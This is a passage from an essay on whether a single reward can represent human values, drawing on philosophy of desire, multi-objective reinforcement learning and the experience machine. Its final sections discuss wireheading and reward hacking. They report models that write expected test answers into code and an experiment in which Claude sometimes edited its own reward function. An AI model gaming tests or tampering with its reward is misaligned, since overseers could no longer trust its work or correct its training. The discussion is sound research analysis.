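Teaching never gets the highest score, because one of the weights is always at least 0.5, so banking or gardening scores at least 0.5 while teaching always scores 0.4. But she might well prefer teaching, because it is the only job that gives her some of both. If teaching scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would get the highest score under equal weights.

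This limits weighted sums, but not single numbers in general. If she scores each job by the lower of its two numbers, banking and gardening get 0 and teaching gets 0.4. Each job still has one number, and the job she wants has the highest.

The difficulty returns when rewards arrive step by step. If she spends one day banking and the next gardening, her totals are (1, 1), so the lower total is 1. But if she scores each day separately by its lower value, she gets 0 both times. The reward therefore has to depend on running totals, as it did for the agent that was cautious about its total. Someone who can alternate between banking and gardening averages 0.5 on both objectives, more than teaching offers on either, so the limit matters most for choices that nobody can split, such as where to raise a child.

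Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a vector makes it easier for an agent to adapt. An agent that has forecast income and free time separately can choose a new job as soon as free time becomes more important, whereas one that has learned only a total has to start learning again. An agent with separate forecasts can also explain which objective it sacrificed, or recognise a trade-off it has never faced. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products could stop and ask a person.

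They see signs of such vectors in animals, because how much food an animal will give up for water changes with its hunger and thirst. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but a single reward that depends on bodily need, like Keramati and Gutkin's, would produce the same change.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop internal ways of handling several objectives, as animals did under natural selection, but think it more practical to build these in. Their case is therefore stronger as advice to designers than as a disproof of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis. An agent with a vector of rewards still needs a rule for choosing when its objectives conflict. If that rule turns every vector into one number, all gaps disappear, though the agent combines the rewards later and with more information.

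### Seven values in a simulated home

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, describe ValuePlanner, an agent that puts several human values on one scale. It operates alone in a simulated home and chooses, without instructions, whether to eat, read, tidy up or play.

The team started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. They dropped power, tradition and universalism because the agent is alone, and split security into two values, looking after one's body and keeping one's surroundings in order. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", which covers tasks such as watering plants and cleaning. They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement and added a new value called "enrichment", for a total of seven.

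Each version of the agent has a personality consisting of seven weights. The total gain from a period of activity is

ΔV = w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇

Here ΔV₁ is the gain on the first value and w₁ is that value's weight for this personality. One language model proposes goals and criticises them, and a conventional planning program works out the necessary actions. Another language model then scores the results on each value from 0 to 10.

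ValuePlanner's average total was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other agents. However, the scoring model inferred the other agents' weights from their behaviour about as accurately as it inferred ValuePlanner's. People who watched ValuePlanner's activities inferred its priorities better than chance. The agent acts on its weights, but this doesn't show that weights describe anyone's values well.

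The formula is a weighted sum, so it has the same limit as in the example of the three jobs. Suppose an evening of games scores 10 for hedonism and 0 for stewardship, an evening of cleaning scores 0 for hedonism and 10 for stewardship, and an evening divided between them scores 4 for each because the agent wastes time switching. No positive weights on these two values would make the divided evening best.

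Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this by telling the scoring model to give lower scores for repetition. If the first hour of either activity scores 6 and the second scores 4, an hour of each scores 6 on both values. With equal weights, the divided evening now scores 6 overall, and an evening spent on only one activity scores 5. The preference for balance comes from how the model scores each value, before the scores are added up.

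The formula also makes any two options comparable. A personality with equal weights is exactly indifferent between an evening of games worth 10 and an evening of cleaning worth 10, so an improvement of 0.1 to either makes it the better option. The formula therefore can't represent Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, in which a small improvement to one career doesn't make it better than the other. The agent itself may be less exact, because the language model that proposes its goals reasons about the weights in words and doesn't have to calculate the sum.

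The meaning of the weights also depends on the scoring scale. If the scoring model doubled its stewardship scores, the same weights would describe someone who cared twice as much about a clean kitchen. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's scores broadly agreed with people's judgements of which activities served a value better. That supports comparing activities within each value, but it doesn't establish that a point of pleasure is worth a point of stewardship.

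### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that preference is a "thin" concept, meaning that it only ranks one option above another. We can know that a person prefers an option without knowing whether they are disposed to choose it, like it more or judge it better overall, or what their reasons are. Concepts such as beauty, humour and health are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluating it.

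The reasons behind a preference matter when a new option appears. Suppose two friends both prefer one film to another, the first because it is more artistic and the second because it is shorter. When a long, artistic film comes out, the first friend will probably like it and the second probably won't, but nobody could predict this from their shared preference alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She first evaluates both options by each of her values, and finds staying better for freedom but moving better for security. She then tries to weigh these judgements against each other, which may produce a ranking or leave the options unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever preferences she has. The model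 keeps her reasons separate from her decision, so it can show whether she stayed because she valued freedom more or because she could not decide. They propose the model for research and have not yet tested it.

A defender of reward can accept much of this. The reward function could take features such as beauty and helpfulness as inputs, and would then give the two friends different rewards for the new film. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such values are not simple features, because judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. This is true, and it makes the inputs hard to compute, but the system could still combine them into a single number. It could also represent the reasons for that number, even though the number itself would not contain them.

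The thinness objection is therefore strongest against treating a record of preferences, or the rewards inferred from it, as a full account of what someone values, and weaker against a reward function built from that person's reasons. Possible gaps in a person's ranking are the more serious problem for that function, because the woman might understand both careers perfectly and still have no ranking of them.

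Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think one utility function may be enough within a limited task, because people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other there. But if an assistant adds up rewards across tasks, and gets 10 for an easy request and 5 for a hard one, it has a reason to talk its user into asking for easy things. The researchers suggest giving such an assistant complete preferences within each task and none between tasks. It would then try to do well at whatever the user asked, without preferring one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such incomplete preferences into large systems.

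## Whether valuing something is the same as being rewarded by it

The marathon runner thinks her promise to her brother is worth keeping even on days when she does not feel like running. A reward function could assign the promise a number, but that would not show that valuing a promise is the same as being rewarded for keeping it. Some philosophers and scientists defend a view close to equating the two, which is that what people desire or value depends on how their brains learn from reward.

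### Desire as what drives learning

The most widely held theory of desire says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes cases that fit this theory badly. A nervous tennis player who believes a certain serve will make him double-fault may be disposed to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Someone can also want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does, and no action of hers could serve that desire.

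The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposes that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward, a theory he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) discusses their example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. On this theory, Juan therefore desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as his partner's approval. He still has this desire when he is asleep, because his brain would still respond to approval in the same way.

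Schroeder argues that one brain system, which releases dopamine, causes the actions, pleasures and thoughts that people associate with desire. He therefore identifies desire with what this system does, much as chemists identified water with H₂O. The theory also explains why some dispositions are not desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. On Schroeder's theory, the man doesn't desire a playing radio if it doesn't drive learning in his brain.

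A strange consequence is that a creature unable to move or feel might still have desires, as long as it could learn in the right way. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious objection. Psychologists call whatever strengthens the behaviour that led to it a reward, while in everyday speech a reward is something a person has earned or worked for. Even if getting a reward in the everyday sense means getting something one wants, a theory of what strengthens behaviour need not explain wanting. The reviewer also doubts Schroeder's view that a hungry child wants a bread roll only as a means of keeping her body in balance.

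Pober agrees that desires belong to the reward system, but thinks Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong part of it. He gives two examples. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, but tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a chocolate bar he remembers loving as a child, but he finds it too sweet. If desire depends on the reward a person receives, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate. Schroeder and Arpaly could reply that Marge wanted a certain taste and didn't know that frogs' legs had it.

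Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge came to want frogs' legs. On his theory, desiring something is having a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. The prediction also comes at the right time, because a desire has to move someone to act before she has what she wants. In reinforcement learning terms, Pober identifies desire with the value function rather than the reward.

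### Values as forecasts with feelings attached

Sotala (2016) similarly suggests, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, that values are concepts that summarize situations in which a person has received rewards. Such a concept takes on a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and the brain stores at least part of its value function through these feelings. If keeping her word has often brought the runner trust and affection, the idea of keeping it may come to feel good in itself, and she could go on valuing it even if the trust and affection stopped.

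Feelings spread between concepts roughly as predictions of reward do. Sotala gives the example of a person who turns down trips to the zoo because he is afraid of snakes. He may come to dread any situation where someone might invite him, and then situations that might lead to those. Feelings about an idea also help predict behaviour. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours.

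Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He also has to choose between wanting and liking, since one can occur without the other. He chooses liking because the values that matter to people seem to involve it. That is reasonable, but he bases the choice on what matters to people rather than on the brain's value function.

Julia Haas gives evaluation an even larger role. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, she argues that people usually divide the mind into reasoning and feeling and overlook a third function, assigning value. This function influences even where people look, and it can apply to equality and justice as well as to food and fire. Taha reports that one example in Haas's discussion with Sutton was a person who takes her litter home partly because others will approve.

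This makes it plausible that one kind of learning contributes to both eye movements and morality. But a forecast of reward that makes someone look at a bright corner of a room is not a value in the everyday sense, because she doesn't think the corner is worth caring about. Haas's argument therefore leaves open what turns such a forecast into something a person values.

### Feeling good about a prospect

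The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasure and displeasure drive nearly all decisions. According to his *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), when someone considers a plan, she imagines carrying it out, and her brain responds to the imagined outcome with some pleasure or displeasure. This feeling becomes part of how she represents the outcome. On his view, desiring something means representing it with pleasure as part of the representation.

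The pleasure that matters here is what a person feels now about a prospect, which need not be a prediction of how she will feel later. This distinguishes the account from motivational hedonism, which it may sound like and which holds that people ultimately act only for the sake of their own pleasure. Suppose a woman leaves her house to her niece in her will. She can't expect to enjoy seeing her niece live there, because she will be dead by then, but picturing it pleases her today.

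Carruthers (2024) adds in *Human Motives* that whether this is hedonism depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure were just a good quality of experience, people might be pursuing that quality. He thinks pleasure instead represents its object as good, roughly as sight represents a tomato as red. On this view, the woman's pleasure is about her niece, which leaves room for real altruism and a sense of duty.

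Carruthers also holds that such feelings can be correct or incorrect, depending on whether they match adaptive value (roughly, how much something helps an organism survive and reproduce). This account fits a taste for sugar better than values. If a couple find the thought of having children unpleasant, their feeling may be a poor guide to reproductive success, but that gives them no reason to think their values are mistaken.

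### Wanting a drug and wanting not to want it

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to take it. Frankfurt called the second want a second-order desire, because it is about another desire. If valuing something meant being strongly drawn to it by reward, the addict would value the drug above everything else, which he would deny.

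Schroeder and Arpaly reply that addiction distorts the forecast of reward but leaves the desire unchanged. Suppose a man's brain predicts a reward of 10 from the drug and 6 from an evening with his daughter. The drug delivers 2 and the evening delivers 6. Measured by the rewards he receives, he desires the evening more, and he takes the drug because his brain overestimates its reward. Schroeder and Arpaly conclude that addiction can reduce his responsibility, because his action does not come from what he intrinsically desires. Pober points out that this excuse depends on what we take desire to be. If desire is the forecast, the man desires the drug more.

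The reply also fails if the drug delivers the full 10, because the man could still wish to be free of it. Sotala suggests that the man may find the idea of being a drug user unpleasant and the idea of quitting pleasant. On this account, his second-order desire is one of his values, though Sotala concedes that the account does not fully explain why people act against such desires. Combining forecasts that discount the future at different rates might help explain this, because an agent that does so can prefer sobriety when the drug is a week away but prefer the drug when it is within reach.

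Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, so it is not automatically more the addict's own than his other desires. He thought we should distinguish what a person wants from what he values, meaning what he judges worth pursuing. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a little that other considerations outweigh.

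Carruthers's theory provides an answer because it separates the pleasure or displeasure in a desire from an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person holds it back. The player could have the urge while being horrified at the prospect of injuring someone. If he also enjoys picturing the blow, we could count only the feelings that remain when he thinks calmly, but then his reflection determines which of his pleasures express his values.

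Reflection may be a contest between feelings. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes people going over a moral problem until one side feels right. Watson's judgement of worth would then be the feeling that wins. Sotala notes that someone may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she thinks about her dilemmas, which complicates the search for her true values.

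### Choosing to be worse off

In 1977 Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Suppose a woman hears that someone is being tortured and tries to stop it. If the news makes her feel sick, she acts partly from sympathy and will feel better if she succeeds. If the news does not make her feel any worse, but she thinks the torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another available option would.

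A reward function does not have to measure a person's own welfare, so this is a problem only for those who equate the two. Byrnes made this point when a reader asked him about a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to protect a secret. He replied that keeping the secret is bad for the captive because of the pain and good because of his drive to be liked and admired. Social rewards are real rewards too, so the captive does whatever seems most motivating on balance.

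We could test this explanation by varying the admiration the captive expects. If he were certain that nobody would ever learn whether he talked, expected admiration would give him no reason to stay silent. But Byrnes also thinks that imagining other people's approval is rewarding in itself, so the theory could fit whether he talked or stayed silent. To test it, we would need to know beforehand how strong the imagined approval was.

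Sen's main complaint was that economists used one ranking to describe a person's choices, her interests, her welfare and her idea of what she ought to do. Byrnes's answer does not remove this problem, because someone could use a number to predict the captive's silence correctly without learning whether silence was good for him.

### Love, respect and admiration

Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1993 that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. A woman may love her brother, admire a pianist and respect a stranger. Her admiration for the pianist doesn't turn into love as it grows. Each attitude also calls for different behaviour. She wants to spend time with her brother and hear the pianist play, while respecting the stranger may only mean leaving him alone.

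Respect is especially hard to describe as an amount. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of treatment is not trying to bring about as many respected refusals as possible. Even if overriding this patient would prevent two other doctors from overriding theirs, she may think she must not do it.

A reward function could handle this by penalising the doctor's own violations and ignoring everyone else's. It could also take love, admiration and respect as separate inputs. Sotala's theory allows this, since each attitude could involve different concepts with different feelings attached. The same defence worked for fear and anger, where the rest of the mind supplied the information missing from the reward number.

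The defence explains how the doctor could choose between respecting a patient and helping him, at least where the two are comparable. But a single number would then represent only how much each attitude counts in her decision. Her attitude is respect because of how she sees the patient and what she thinks she owes him.

### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A woman floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would have no idea that she was in a tank. We can set out the argument against hedonism like this:

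1. The machine would give her a more pleasant life than she would otherwise have.
2. If pleasure were all she valued, she would plug in.
3. She would refuse.
4. Therefore, she values something besides pleasure.

Nozick suggested that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also suggested that they want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person.

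People may not accept the first premise even when asked to assume it. The philosopher Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that some people who refused the machine gave reasons the story was meant to exclude, such as the risk that the machine would break down.

The second premise holds if people choose whatever they think will bring them the most pleasure, but not if they choose by how a prospect feels now, as Carruthers thinks. Suppose the woman predicts 100 units of pleasure in the machine and 60 outside, but the thought of the tank disgusts her now. That feeling will make her refuse. The experience machine is therefore no objection to Carruthers's account of how people decide. It still counts against the idea that pleasure is all they value, because her disgust is about losing touch with the world.

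The third premise is a claim about what people would do. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them that they were prisoners in real life, 87% chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay, and when he told them that they were millionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have left. De Brigard suggested that people tend to prefer the life they already have, whether it is real or not.

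Later studies support this in part. Weijers asked people what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in such a machine, and their answers were much more evenly divided than answers to Nozick's version. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that more people would take a pill with similar effects than would enter the machine, so the tank and electrodes may also put people off.

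These results weaken the third premise, but they don't show that people are indifferent to reality. About half of De Brigard's students would have given up everything they knew for a real life they were told nothing about. Those who refused to leave for a prison may have valued reality, but not enough to be jailed for it.

### Why an agent might leave its reward button alone

A learning agent faces a similar choice in wireheading, which means obtaining its reward signal directly. An agent that valued only the signal would have every reason to do this. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) sees this as part of a wider puzzle. Reward has to be simple enough for a brain to learn from, but it is also supposed to be what the agent is trying to achieve. If reward consists of innate signals from food, sex and injury, science and love are only means to those signals. If it consists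 of reaching sophisticated goals, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how people learned those goals before they had any goals to pursue.

He solves this by separating the two roles. A reward signal is evidence about how good something is, just as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, because she has learned something she could not learn from its taste. A signal from an electrode would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, so an agent that understood this would have no reason to seek it.

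This explains why wireheading seems like a mistake, but it leaves open what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx calls this "basic value" and defines it by its role in motivation, without claiming that anything in the world corresponds to it. If nothing does, it is hard to say why the electrode's signal is misleading and the doughnut's is not.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2022), also distinguishes what teaches an agent from what it wants. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. When the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing it would lead it to press the button more often and collect less rubbish. The robot leaves the button alone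 because its training has made it want to collect rubbish.

TurnTrout thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who has come to care about dogs can see that she would stop looking after them if she wireheaded. He also disputes the argument that keeping the agents that get the most reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to have as many as possible. And if the goal in training is always the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

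He admits that people care about reward to some extent. If most people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, he expects they would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

The main objection to TurnTrout's argument is that it applies only to a narrow class of agents, those trained by methods that strengthen successful actions directly, without planning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that picks the plan it predicts will bring the most reward will press the button if it predicts more reward from pressing it. Even a method without planning might train a network that learns to plan this way. TurnTrout accepts that some theoretical agents would seize the button, but doubts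 that real ones resemble them.

TurnTrout had argued that a new agent could not start out seeking reward, because it would have no concept of reward. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. TurnTrout withdraws the argument in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now thinks it more likely than before that some systems will seek reward for its own sake.

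TurnTrout still thinks the evidence supports his view. Models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem, but that is different from wanting the score itself. In an Anthropic experiment that encouraged Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but TurnTrout acknowledges that a model could also pursue reward without tampering, and that nobody knows how to test reliably for that motive. He has made a testable prediction that ordinary training will not produce a system that tampers to get reward and chooses reward over finishing its task more than 70% of the time.

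### The mathematician and the pill

A reader raised a human version of this problem with Byrnes. Most mathematicians would refuse a drug that made them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If people learn from reward, the reader asked, what kind of learning makes them refuse the drug?

Byrnes replied that proving the hypothesis is not innately rewarding. He guesses that mathematicians want to prove it because understanding something and being admired are rewarding. What they would say therefore depends on what the pill does:

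| Offer | Answer Byrnes expects |
|---|---|
| Real understanding of something important, and real admiration, but no proof of the hypothesis | Yes |
| A false memory of having proved it | No |
| The pleasant feeling alone, as from cocaine | No |
| The proof, told in secret, with permission to take the credit | Yes from some people |

The last offer brings admiration, so Byrnes has to explain why anyone would refuse it. He suggests that social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, and that many people are not drawn to admiration they would get under false pretences.

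The mathematician can refuse the pleasant feeling because reward and value are different. Suppose she gives an afternoon's work a value of 3 and taking the drug a value of −2, because she sees it as a threat to her work. She chooses to work. If someone then forced the drug on her and it produced a reward of 100, a step size of 0.5 would raise its value from −2 to 49, and she would want it the next day. Byrnes compares wireheading to addiction in this respect. Trying a drug changes what a person wants, but she decides whether to try it using the values she already has, and understanding how it works is not enough to make her addicted.

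The reader found this too delicate. He argued that a simple agent might enjoy watching videos of its button being pressed, a smarter one would care about the real button, and an even smarter one might notice the wire behind it. He thought people care about the world because evolution built that concern into them, while an agent relying only on its own reward would be drawn towards wireheading. Byrnes answered that an agent could fully understand the wire and still believe that cutting into it would destroy what it cared about.

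Another reader doubted that people would keep refusing to wirehead. When Byrnes said he found it hard to believe that any amount of reflection would make him content with a future without friendship and compassion, the reader replied that people might well choose wireheading after enough reflection, and that it could include artificial friends. The reader could think of two reasons not to wirehead now: we may yet discover good reasons against it, and it would be better to wait until we have more resources and security. He expected both to disappear eventually.
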